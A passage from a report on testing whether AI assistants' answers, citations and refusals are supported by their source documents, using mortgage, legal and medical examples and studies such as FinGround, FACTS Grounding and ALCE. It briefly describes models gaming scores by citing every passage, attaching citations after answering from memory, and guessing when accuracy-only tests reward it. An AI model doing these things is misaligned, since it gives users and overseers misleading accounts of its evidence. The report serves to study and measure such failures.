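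Losing a claim is the most dangerous of these faults, because the score goes up and nothing looks wrong. Fronset's *Fails Less, Fails Silently* (2026) compared models on refining factual claims. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash failed 25.4% of the time and MiniMax M3 38.0%, but Gemini mostly failed by dropping material. Fronset gives no sample sizes, so the gap between the models may mean little. Still, a firm that picks its splitter by failure rate alone could end up with the one whose failures are hardest to notice. A simple safeguard is to have software confirm that every number in the answer appears in at least one claim.

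Splitting answers too little causes different errors. An early version of FinGround checked answers without splitting them and missed faulty calculations inside longer statements. Guo and colleagues used one model with the same instructions to split every system's answers in their comparisons. Any firm comparing two assistants should do the same, because otherwise part of the difference between them may come from how their answers were split.

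### Kinds of checker

The cheapest way to label each claim is with an entailment classifier, a small model that estimates whether a passage implies the claim. Developers usually train these models on general sentence pairs, which rarely involve arithmetic. Guo and colleagues found that generic classifiers failed on ratios and profit margins even when given the right passage.

A small model can also be trained to check claims against a source document, using examples made for the task. The best-known is *MiniCheck*, which Tang, Laban and Durrett published in 2024. They used GPT-4 to write realistic factual errors, including some that a reader can detect only by combining several sentences, and trained small models to spot them. They reported that *MiniCheck* was about as accurate as GPT-4 at about 1/400 of the cost.

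A large LLM judge needs no special training and can explain its labels. It follows written instructions, so a firm can change the judging rules in an afternoon. But it is slower and more expensive.

Guo and colleagues compared checkers of each kind on their 1,200 answers about company filings. They report F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are unsupported or contradicted, and recall is the share of such claims that the checker flags. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a checker can't do well by flagging everything or almost nothing.

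| Checker | Kind | F1 | Cost per question | Time for 95% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with finance instructions | Large LLM judge | 95.0% | 4.7 cents | 8.2 seconds |
| FinGround's own model | Small trained checker | 91.4% | 0.3 cents | 3.8 seconds |
| FActScore's method with GPT-4o | Large LLM judge | 76.7% | not given | not given |
| HHEM, from the company Vectara | Small classifier | 76.3% | 0.1 cents | 2.1 seconds |
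| SelfCheckGPT | Compares several answers from one model | 72.8% | 6.2 cents | 12.4 seconds |

GPT-4o's two scores are 18 points apart, so the procedure used with the model matters a great deal. With FActScore's general-purpose splitting and the same check for every claim, GPT-4o did about as well as a classifier that costs a tenth of a cent. SelfCheckGPT came last and cost the most. It looks for disagreement among repeated answers, so it can miss a mistake that the model makes every time.

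The comparison favours FinGround's model in some ways, because the model learned from 3,200 examples labelled by GPT-4o and its 91.4% score measures agreement with GPT-4o's labels. Scoring against GPT-4o's labels seems to make little difference, since the model scored 90.8% against three finance experts on 200 examples. Its score fell to about 88% on answers written by models from other companies. Training on finance examples also helps competing models. HHEM rose to 81.7% after the researchers fine-tuned it on 500 of them.

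GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models are now available, so the table is more useful for comparing kinds of checker than for choosing a product. A checker's rank in one field also doesn't carry over to another. GPT-4o, for example, did badly on the long answers of FACTS Grounding, described below. A bank should choose by testing two or three candidates on a few hundred of its own claims, labeled by people who know its mortgages.

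### FinGround's claim types and recalculated sums

FinGround sorts claims into six types and checks each type differently. The mortgage examples here are invented, and the shares come from Guo and colleagues' test set.

| Type | Mortgage example | How FinGround checks such claims | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | The rate in year 2 is 2% | Match the value to a table cell | 31.2% |
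| Temporal | The rate falls in year 3 | Compare the dates or periods | 18.7% |
| Comparative | This year's rate is lower than last year's | Redo the comparison | 16.8% |
| Entity-attribute | Your mortgage is a fixed-rate one | Match the name to its description | 14.3% |
| Computational | Your charge is £600 | Rebuild the formula and recalculate | 13.8% |
| Regulatory | The FCA requires us to quote a cash value | Look up the rule | 5.2% |

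Computational claims were wrong most often, at 28.4%, and regulatory ones least often, at 8.3%. For a computational claim, FinGround identifies the formula that the claim implies from a library of 47, finds the input figures in the tables and recalculates the result. It accepts the claim if the two results are within 0.5% of each other. For the mortgage claim, the formula would be

charge = rate × (repayment − allowance × balance)

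and recalculation gives £200, so the £600 fails. A bank would have to add this formula itself, because the library is for company accounts. It would also want a tighter tolerance. A margin of 0.5% is sensible for rounded profit figures, but on a £10,000 charge it would let through an error of £50.

On 200 computational claims, FinGround caught every error and FActScore's method caught 57%. FinGround's F1 in this comparison was 98.5%, but Guo and colleagues report 90.2% for computational claims across the whole test set, which is the safer figure to quote. The two methods differ in several ways, including how they split claims and match them to evidence, so the ablations, which remove one part of FinGround at a time, are better evidence of what each part contributes. The table shows the percentage of claims in the final answers that were contradicted or had no evidence. FinQA asks for calculations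 from company earnings reports, and TAT-QA mixes text with tables.

| System | FinQA | TAT-QA | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 18.6% | 15.2% | 22.4% |
| FinGround | 3.6% | 3.8% | 4.9% |
| FinGround without claim types | 7.2% | 8.1% | 11.7% |
| FinGround without its table search | 5.9% | 10.6% | 9.4% |

Treating all claims alike, rather than sorting them by type, roughly doubled the rate of bad claims. Three types gave an F1 of 87.1% and six gave 91.4%. Ten gave 91.7%, a gain over six that could easily be chance. With twelve, human labellers began to disagree about which type a claim belonged to.

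Better search explains part of FinGround's lead over GPT-4o. When Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same passages, its rate on FinQA fell from 18.6% to 11.3%. Checking and rewriting claims accounts for the further fall to 3.6%. Testing every system with the same passages is good practice, because otherwise a firm may credit its checker with an improvement that came from the search.

FinGround removed most of the unsupported claims, but its accuracy on FinQA was only slightly higher than GPT-4o's. Its final answers were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 73.4% for GPT-4o. An answer can use real figures from the filing that are the wrong ones for the question. When FinGround deleted bad claims without replacing them, the rate of bad claims stayed at 3.6% but accuracy fell to 70.2%.

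Rewriting a claim introduced a new error in 4.1% of 300 cases, so a bank should check the answer again after any repair. Small errors are also harder to catch than large ones. FinGround caught 71.4% of false figures that were within 5% of the true value. For the mortgage customer, such an error might be a stated charge of £205. FinGround's false alarms came mainly from hedged wording such as "approximately" and from figures that a company had later restated. A bank's documents are full of similar hedges, such as "we may charge".

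In a four-week trial, 24 analysts at a financial firm asked the system 1,847 questions and found 27 errors that it had missed. Of these errors, 56% were in computational claims that could not be checked by recalculation because the passages returned by the search lacked the necessary input figures.

### Tables, long documents and claims that need several passages

A table cell can't be interpreted without its row and column headings, and software that splits documents often separates them. Caillaut and colleagues give the example of a question about net cash from operating activities in 2023. The retrieved text has a row with that label and the figures $5,641 and $9,108, but no years above them. Their finance model answered "$5,641", which matches the reference answer apart from the missing "million", and the LLM judge gave it a faithfulness score of 0.20. The untuned model gave $9,108 in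 a full sentence and scored 1.00. Neither score is justified, because the passage contains both figures but doesn't show which is for 2023.

The researchers suspect that the judge preferred full sentences to bare figures. If so, that preference could weaken their conclusion that the human-written reference answers contain more hallucinations than the models' answers. The reference answers scored 14 to 21 points lower for faithfulness, but some may have lost points for being short.

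FinGround keeps the headings attached to every piece of a table. This took three attempts because the simpler methods failed on merged cells and multi-level headings. A mortgage price list with years across the top and products down the side would cause the same trouble. In the ablation, removing table search nearly tripled the rate of bad claims on TAT-QA, which suggests the effort was worthwhile.

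For long documents, the tester can give the checker the whole text or search for passages that seem relevant and give it only those. A search can miss the crucial line. Using the whole text avoids that risk but takes more computing, and the checker still has to find the line among thousands of others. FinGround's method of matching claims to evidence had an F1 of 87.2%, against 70.1% for taking the best match by shared words, so even the better method mismatches a fair number of claims.

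Claims that depend on several passages are harder still to check. One shortcut is to check a claim against each passage separately and keep the best result. Suppose one passage gives the mortgage's 2% charge rate and another gives the free allowance. Neither passage alone implies that the charge is £200, so the checker rejects the correct figure. It may also accept the wrong figure of £600, because the passage with the rate, read alone, seems to imply that 2% of the full £30,000 is due.

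When a claim depends on several passages, the checker should receive all of them together. For a calculation, a formula makes it possible to check that nothing is missing, because it lists the inputs. If the checker has a rate, a repayment and a balance but no allowance, it should withhold the label and search again. This works only for calculations that someone has written down in advance. Gaps in reasoning across several passages accounted for 29% of the errors that FinGround missed on its test set.

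### FACTS Grounding

The best-known public test of grounding in long documents is Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024). Each of its 1,719 examples contains a document, an instruction to answer only from that document, and a user's request, such as for a summary or an explanation. The documents are up to 32,000 tokens long, or about 20,000 words. Medicine, law and finance account for 69% of the examples, so the test is more relevant to regulated firms than most. It leaves out mathematics and complex reasoning, so it contains nothing like the £200 calculation. Google DeepMind published 860 examples and kept 859 private so that developers could not tune their models to the whole set.

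Each answer has to pass two tests. LLM judges first decide whether it meets the request, which rules out evasive replies. In one example from the benchmark, the user asks for the main reasons why a company's revenue fell. The reply "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is fully grounded but fails because it doesn't give those reasons. The judges then decide whether the answer is grounded in the document. They give one verdict on the whole answer, which fails if even one claim that needs a source is ungrounded. The mortgage reply with the £600 would fail this test, although its support rate was 60%.

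The original version used three judges from different companies (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) because models tend to favour answers from their own model family. The final score is the average of the judges' scores, so an answer the judges disagree on earns partial credit.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes version 2 of the benchmark, which keeps version 1's documents and requests but replaces the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and revises their instructions. The researchers chose these judges by comparing candidates with human raters on 320 answers. The published rates imply that the human raters found 252 of these answers grounded and 68 ungrounded.

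| Judge | Version of the instructions | Ungrounded answers caught, of 68 | Grounded answers wrongly failed, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 19 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 20 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 46 | 69 |

The old judges missed most of the ungrounded answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro still matched human verdicts on 80.9% of the answers, more than any other candidate, because most answers were grounded and it passed nearly all of them. Passing every answer would have given 78.8% agreement. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose judges by an F1 averaged over grounded and ungrounded answers. For the same reason, a bank should ask any supplier how many ungrounded answers its checker catches, as well as how often it agrees with people.

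Stricter judges produce lower scores. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists Gemini 2.5 Flash at 85.3%, apparently under the first version of the benchmark. The model scored 69.9% under version 2. The benchmark's requests had not changed, so most of the 15-point drop probably comes from the judging. Buyers can learn very little from a supplier's FACTS score unless they know which version produced it.

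In the December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro led on grounding with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since then, so these results are too dated to guide a decision about which model to buy.

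Newer models did not always do better. Gemini 3 Pro scored below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, almost 20 points below GPT-5. A bank should therefore repeat its grounding tests before it moves to a newer model. The scores may also be close to the maximum possible with these judges. If the judges wrongly fail grounded answers as often as they did in the trial with human raters, a model that never made an ungrounded claim would score only about 78%. The judges' error rates may well be different on newer models' answers, but the best model's score of 76% does not show that it invents something in a quarter of its answers. Correcting a score for the judges' errors requires human labels on a sample of the answers.

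### A check against patient records

Checking a claim against a patient's record is difficult because the record is long, many people wrote it over many years, and the evidence for one statement may be spread over several notes. *VeriFact*, a system that Chung and colleagues described in 2025, checks text written by a language model against such records. It splits the text into simple statements, searches the patient's notes for evidence on each, and uses a language model to judge whether the notes support it.

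To test VeriFact, the researchers took the part of a hospital discharge summary that recounts the patient's stay, split it into statements and had clinicians label each one against the patient's record. VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' combined labels up to 92.7% of the time. The highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%.

The researchers take this as a sign that VeriFact is better at the task than the average clinician, but the two figures are not quite comparable. Combining several people's labels and settling their disagreements removes individual mistakes, so the combined labels are easier to agree with than one person's. Agreement can also look high for the same reason it did with Gemini 1.5 Pro. If the notes support most statements, a checker can agree with clinicians most of the time and still miss many of the errors. A hospital would need to know what share of the unsupported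 statements VeriFact detects, especially those about drugs and allergies.

Medical statements also show the difference between contradicted and unsupported claims. Suppose a summary lists "no known allergies" but the notes never mention allergies. The record doesn't contradict this, but nobody may have asked the patient. A checker should label the statement unsupported, and a doctor should find out before prescribing. A checker that treats the lack of any mention as confirmation would pass the statement.

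## Whether a citation supports the sentence it is attached to

Many assistants put a citation next to each statement so that a customer or an employee can check it. A claim check compares an answer with every passage the model received, while a citation check compares one sentence with the passage the assistant cites for it. The citation check covers four questions.

| Question | How a citation in the mortgage answer could fail | How to check |
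|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | It points to section 14 of mortgage terms that end at section 12 | Software looks the section up |
| Does it support the sentence? | The 2% rate carries a link to a page on paying by bank transfer | Compare the sentence with the passage |
| Is it the right authority? | It points to last year's price list, or to the list for buy-to-let mortgages | Check the date, product, jurisdiction and paragraph |
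| Did the model use it? | The model recalled 2% from its training, then attached the price list | Change the document and ask again |

A link to an undated copy of last year's price list can pass the checks for existence and support. A supplier that promises "real citations" is promising only that the cited sources exist, which is the check in the top row.

### Citation recall and precision

The two standard citation scores come from ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023).

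- Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations, read together, fully support. A sentence with no citation scores 0.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute support. A citation scores 0 if its sentence lacks full support. It also scores 0 if it can't support the sentence alone and the sentence's other citations support it without its help.

Suppose the mortgage assistant has three passages. Passage A is the price list with the rates, B is the clause with the free allowance, and C explains how to pay by bank transfer. The assistant gives a three-sentence answer to a customer who is in year 2 and owes £200,000.

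| Sentence | Citations | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charge in year 2 is 2% | A, C | Yes, by A | 1 of 2 |
| You can repay 10% of your balance free each year | B | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Repaying £30,000 will cost you £200 | A | No, because the allowance is in B | 0 of 1 |

citation recall = 2 ÷ 3 ≈ 67%

citation precision = 2 ÷ 4 = 50%

The £200 is correct, and A contains the rate, but a customer who opened only A would work out £600. If the assistant adds B to the last sentence, recall rises to 100%. Both of that sentence's citations now count, because it needs both passages, and precision rises to 4 ÷ 5 = 80%.

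ALCE uses an entailment classifier to judge whether citations support the sentences they are attached to. The classifier agreed with human labels 85.1% of the time on citation recall and 77.6% on citation precision. Precision is harder partly because the classifier cannot recognise partial support, as people can.

### How a score can reward too many citations

The easiest way to raise citation recall is to cite everything. If the assistant puts A, B and C after all three sentences, every sentence has full support and recall is 100%. Only four of the nine citations count, so precision is 44%. A bank that measured only recall would prefer this version to the original, although its customers would have to open nine links to find the four useful ones. In Katerenchuk and colleagues' banking test, an untuned model similarly beat the tuned one on citation quality by citing many passages regardless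 of relevance.

Precision does not detect all unnecessary citations either. If the price list appears on five pages of the bank's website, each copy supports the 2% rate by itself, so an answer that cites all five scores 100%. Gao and colleagues did not require the smallest set of citations, because readers may welcome several sources for a critical claim such as medical advice.

The rule can also penalise a useful citation. Suppose a marketing leaflet contains both the rate and the allowance, and the assistant cites both the leaflet and the price list for the £200 figure. The leaflet supports the figure by itself and the price list doesn't, so ALCE marks the price list as irrelevant. But the price list sets the charge, and a careful bank would want the customer to see it.

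Which model scores higher can depend on how strictly the metric treats extra citations. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same outputs under ALCE's definition of precision and under a revised, more lenient one. Llama 2 7B led GPT-3.5 by 61.6 to 39.5 under ALCE's definition but trailed it by 70.3 to 72.3 under the revised one. Both models are obsolete, but a buyer can still learn little from a citation score without knowing its formula.

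A more direct remedy is to have an expert list the references that each question needs and to count the extras. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) did this in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, a test of eight assistants on the EU AI Act. Their score for each question is

reference conciseness = expected references ÷ (expected references + extra references)

so an answer that needs one article and cites five gets 1 ÷ 5 = 20%. In the simpler of their two test modes, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with web search found 99.1% of the expected articles and annexes but scored 52.3% for conciseness, which is roughly one extra reference for every expected one. The specialist assistant from Pharos Labs found slightly fewer (95.4%) and scored 83.4%. The weakness of this method is that a reference may count as extra only because the expert didn't think of it.

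Any automated score also becomes less reliable once developers use it to choose answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automated recall. On one set of factual questions, the automated score rose by 8.6 points, but the score from human graders rose by only 4.6. A firm that selects answers with one checker should measure the result with a different checker or with human graders.

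### The study of legal research tools

Law is a demanding test of citations because legal databases keep court decisions that later courts have overruled. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate legal research in the United States, launched AI research assistants in 2023 and early 2024 and advertised them as largely free of invented law. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *Hallucination-Free?* between March and May 2024. They used 202 questions, registered publicly in advance so that they couldn't select the ones the tools got wrong.

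- 80 were general research questions, some of them from practice papers for the bar exam.
- 70 had answers that depended on the court or the date, such as questions about overruled cases.
- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.
- 22 contained a false premise.

Graders with legal training marked each answer by hand. Any false information made an answer incorrect. A correct answer was "ungrounded" if its key statements had no citation, and "misgrounded" if they had one but the source didn't support them or didn't apply. As an example of misgrounding, the researchers gave the true statement that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, cited to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded. This is stricter than the usual test of grounding, which would pass an answer that faithfully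 reports a retrieved case from the wrong state. Here, that answer was misgrounded.

The last column below divides the hallucinated answers by the accurate and hallucinated ones together. "Incomplete" covers refusals and ungrounded answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without the incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
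| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI on the headline rate only because it often failed to give a full answer. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated on 43% of the questions, so the database helped, but much less than the advertising implied. Each of these figures combines false statements with true ones that cite the wrong source, so none is a citation error rate. The figures also count whole answers, which puts Westlaw at a disadvantage. Its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and so had more room for an error.

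The mistakes show that a working link doesn't prove the source supports the sentence. Lexis+ AI described a rule about searching vehicles as good law and cited a real California case, *People v. Lopez*, which had overturned the decision behind the rule. Westlaw's answer said a court had recognised players' full rights in their digital creations in the game *Second Life*. The cited passage contains almost those words, but the court was describing what the defendant company had announced. A search for matching words would accept that citation, and a lawyer who read the passage quickly might accept it too.

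Magesh and colleagues also looked for the causes of hallucinated answers, and an answer could have more than one. Poor search contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers and 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's, and citations to law that did not apply contributed to 38% and 23%, respectively. On this evidence, LexisNexis most needed to improve its search, and Thomson Reuters needed a model that interpreted cases more accurately.

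### The vendors' objections

Thomson Reuters first objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product. The original study covered only Ask Practical Law AI, which searches how-to guides and checklists, and omitted the company's main research tool. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports the complaint and the researchers' reply that the company had refused three requests for access. The complaint was fair, but when Thomson Reuters granted access, its main tool hallucinated on a third of the questions, about twice the rate of Ask Practical Law AI.

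Thomson Reuters also objected to the study's questions. Mike Dahn, its head of Westlaw product management, wrote that internal tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions customers actually ask, and that the study included types they rarely or never ask. Two lawyers graded each internal result and a more senior one settled disagreements. This is a sound method, but Dahn's reply does not include the questions or grading rules for outsiders to check. Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions were deliberately hard and that their rates do not estimate how often the tools fail in ordinary use. Both figures could therefore be right, and a law firm can find out which is closer to its own experience only by testing the tools on its own questions.

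Jeffrey Pfeifer, LexisNexis's chief product officer, objected to the researchers' definition of hallucination. He told LawNext that it was broader than the company's, and that Lexis+ AI gave "hallucination-free linked legal citations", meaning that each link led to a document the user could open. The company was therefore promising only that the cited documents existed, not that they supported the answer. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet this standard by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*.

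Pfeifer added that a newer version had come out in late April 2024, after most of the testing, and this objection has grown stronger since. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with the study because it appears to cover older versions of the products. The study's definitions are still worth reusing, but its rates are out of date.

Newer tests grade authority separately. In October 2025 the benchmarking company Vals AI compared three other legal research products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT and with lawyers. The legal products were about as accurate as ChatGPT and cited more authoritative sources. The comparison did not include Westlaw or Lexis+ AI, so we can't tell from it whether they have improved. In the 2026 test by Virgolin and colleagues, all eight assistants found the right article of the EU AI Act more often than the right paragraph,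 so even recent systems still have trouble pinpointing the law.

### Medical answers and their sources

SourceCheckup (Wu et al., *Nature Communications*, 2025) uses a language model to check each statement in a medical answer against the web pages the answer cites. Its verdicts matched the consensus of three doctors about 88% of the time. The researchers applied it to seven models and 800 common medical questions, which produced about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources.

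Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of the answers contained at least one statement that no cited page supported. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements and nearly half of all answers lacked full support. If statements failed independently at that rate, about 83% of answers with five statements would contain at least one failure, so the failures probably cluster in certain answers, perhaps those where the search found poor pages. A hospital could therefore withhold any answer with several unsupported statements and send the question to a person.

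The method is lenient in that a statement passes if any page cited in the answer supports it, even if the link beside the statement leads to a different page. An unsupported statement may still be medically correct, but a doctor who followed the link couldn't confirm a dose from it.

### Citations attached after the answer

A citation can pass every check so far even if the cited passage played no part in producing the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this "post-rationalization". For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from memory, then look for a passage that agrees. The paper defines a citation as faithful only if the passage was retrieved, supports the statement and causally influenced it.

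Some systems are designed to add citations after the answer is written. In one of Gao and colleagues' set-ups, ChatGPT answered without seeing any passages, and software then cited the closest match for each sentence. The answers contained almost as many of the expected facts as when ChatGPT read the passages first (38.3% against 40.4%), but citation recall was much lower (26.7% against 73.6%). Many sentences were correct, but no passage was similar enough for the software to find support.

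Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw also added citations in a second pass and suppressed those to cases marked as overruled, which would explain why some answers stated overruled law without a citation. If they are right, a feature meant to protect lawyers from overruled cases removed the citations that would have exposed the error.

When a model writes its answer and citations together, it is harder to tell where they came from. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, which Cohere built for RAG, in four steps.

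1. They gave it a question with five passages and recorded which short phrases in the answer had citations, such as "Emperor penguin".
2. They added one of those phrases to the end of a different passage, where it had no factual context.
3. They asked the question again with the altered passage included.
4. Where the phrase reappeared in the new answer, they checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for it.

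The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. The researchers infer that the model often chooses citations by matching words.

The 57% has a narrower meaning than the paper's abstract suggests. It is the rate at which one model cited a doctored passage under the most favourable condition, and it does not measure how many ordinary citations are afterthoughts. The model could also have mistaken a relevant passage that ends with the answer for real evidence. Wallat and colleagues describe their evidence as limited, and *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) repeats the test and adds a control.

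*Cited but Unused* (2026) tests more directly whether a model used the retrieved passages. It replaces a value everywhere in them, including the titles, and generates the answer again. If the new answer keeps the original value, the model relied on memory. The test excludes questions that mention the value and answers that contain both values or neither. It is limited because the replacement creates a conflict between the passage and the model's memory. A model that repeats the original value despite the change may still read the passage properly when the two agree.

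### Does a firm need to know where the answer came from?

A firm that only wants answers it can verify has a good case for ignoring whether the model took its answer from the source it cites. Lawyers often remember a rule first and look up the authority afterwards, and nobody objects if the authority is sound. If the current price list supports the £200, the customer can rely on the figure wherever the model got it. If the bank raises its rate to 2.7% and the model keeps answering 2%, a support check will catch the mismatch, because the new price list contradicts the answer.

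This defence works only if the check runs on every live answer. A bank that tests support once, before release, learns only that the model's memory and the documents agreed on that day. It needs the changed-document test to check whether its answers will reflect the next price change. The risk is probably greater for hospitals and law firms than for banks, since models learn much public medicine and law in training but little about one bank's charges.

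Support checks also miss selective citation. If one approved document gives £200 and another gives £180, a model that has already produced the answer £200 can cite only the first. To catch this, the tester has to search for passages that contradict the answer.

Once a firm has checked that a cited document supports an answer, it can truthfully say so to a supervisor or a court. It needs a separate test before it can say that the assistant reached the answer from that document.

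## When the assistant should answer, decline or correct the question

Claim checks and citation checks test the answer the assistant gave, but not whether it should have answered. Suppose the mortgage customer asks what it will cost to repay £30,000, and the search returns only a page about paying by bank transfer. Any figure the assistant gives is a guess, even if it happens to be £200. The assistant should say that it can't find the charge and offer to pass the question to someone who can.

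### Answerable questions and the four outcomes

A question is answerable if the retrieved passages, together with what the user has said, support an answer. Those passages may lack an answer that is elsewhere in the document collection. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) wrote 700 questions that their collection could answer, and their search returned the necessary passage for 91.0% of them. A tester therefore needs two labels for each question: whether the collection contains the answer, for judging the whole assistant, and whether the retrieved passages contain it, for judging the model.

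| | The passages support an answer | The passages do not support an answer |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant answers | Right to answer, though the answer may still be wrong | Unsupported answer |
| The assistant declines | Over-refusal | Correct abstention |

Two rates summarise the bottom row:

over-refusal rate = answerable questions declined ÷ all answerable questions

correct abstention rate = unanswerable questions declined ÷ all unanswerable questions

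Misleading passages are a hard case. In one condition, *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaces the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and counts only abstention as correct. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports that in tests on small models, an instruction to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. This is unsurprising, because an assistant can't tell from an undated copy of last year's price list that the prices are out of date. A question about those prices is answerable under the definition above, and the bank needs to correct its documents.

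### How tests reward guessing or refusing

If every question in a test set is answerable, declining is always a mistake and the test can't detect an assistant that never declines. Adding unanswerable questions helps only if the assistant earns credit for declining them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a test gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", declining is never the best choice. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while declining earns none. The proof also covers systems that search documents. Of ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

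Error rates have the opposite weakness, because a supplier can lower them by making its assistant decline more questions, without improving a single answer.

A follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right, got 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. Ranking the models by right answers puts o4-mini first, although it made almost four times as many errors. When the researchers told both models that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini declined almost nothing and got slightly more right than o4-mini (21.8% against 20.2%).

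### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose in both papers is to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −L for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, its average score is

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero, the score for declining, only when p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the tester sets

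L = t ÷ (1 − t)

| Confidence needed, t | Penalty for a wrong answer, L |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

At t = 0.9, one wrong answer cancels out nine right ones. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula and the 2026 paper both give 3.) The 2026 paper credits work from 1970 on penalties for errors. The researchers add a proposal to state the penalty in the question, so that the model can adjust how cautious it is.

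The penalty can change which system scores higher. Suppose the bank tests two assistants on 100 questions. The bold one gets 85 right, gets 8 wrong and declines 7. The cautious one gets 70 right, gets 2 wrong and declines 28.

| t | Bold assistant | Cautious assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 85 − 8 = 77 | 70 − 2 = 68 |
| 0.75 | 85 − 24 = 61 | 70 − 6 = 64 |
| 0.9 | 85 − 72 = 13 | 70 − 18 = 52 |

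The scores are equal when L is 2.5, or t is about 0.71.

Firms rarely know what an error costs, which makes L hard to set, but this matters less when they are choosing between systems. In principle, a bank could work out L from its accounts. If a right answer saves £5 of staff time compared with a hand-over, and a wrong one costs £45 in complaints and compensation, L is 9. But the £45 would be a rough guess, and a wrong repayment charge does more harm than a wrong branch opening time. The 2025 paper itself calls penalties based on real harm "impractical", because they depend on the question, the application and the users. To choose between the bold and the cautious assistant, however, the bank only has to decide whether a wrong answer is more than 2.5 times as bad as a right one is good.

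The rule also penalises all errors equally, so an answer of "£205" loses as many points as an answer of "£600". It gives 0 for declining a question, whether the question is unanswerable or the price list answers it, so a firm should report the four outcomes alongside the score.

Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a threshold. A firm could put one in the assistant's instructions, but the 2026 results suggest that this would not be enough. The researchers told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how the scoring worked, and the models declined more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero on SimpleQA, so they would have done better by declining every question. SimpleQA's questions are obscure, and a bank's assistant given the right passage should do much better.

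In one simple check, the model answered each question twice and declined if it judged the two answers inconsistent. With no stated penalty, the check cut Gemini 3 Pro's right answers from 71% to 61% but raised its score at a penalty of 1 from 0.43 to 0.52, so a team that looked only at right answers would have rejected it.

### Refusals in a banking test

In the banking test by Katerenchuk and colleagues, human annotators marked whether each of the 258 questions could be answered from its five passages. The passages for the unanswerable questions were on the right topic but lacked the necessary information.

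| Model | Questions declined | Citation score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, untuned | 4.3% | 80.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2% | 70.8 |
| FinRAG-12B, the tuned version of Gemma 3 | 12.0% | 73.1 |

The abstention rates alone can't confirm the researchers' belief that 12.0% is the right balance. If 20 of 100 questions are unanswerable, an assistant that declines exactly those 20 has an abstention rate of 20%, but so does one that answers all 20 and declines 20 answerable questions instead.

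A comparison of training methods on the same questions provides more useful evidence. To teach the model to decline, the researchers added training examples whose passages did not contain the answer. They then compared four ways of combining public data with their own banking data.

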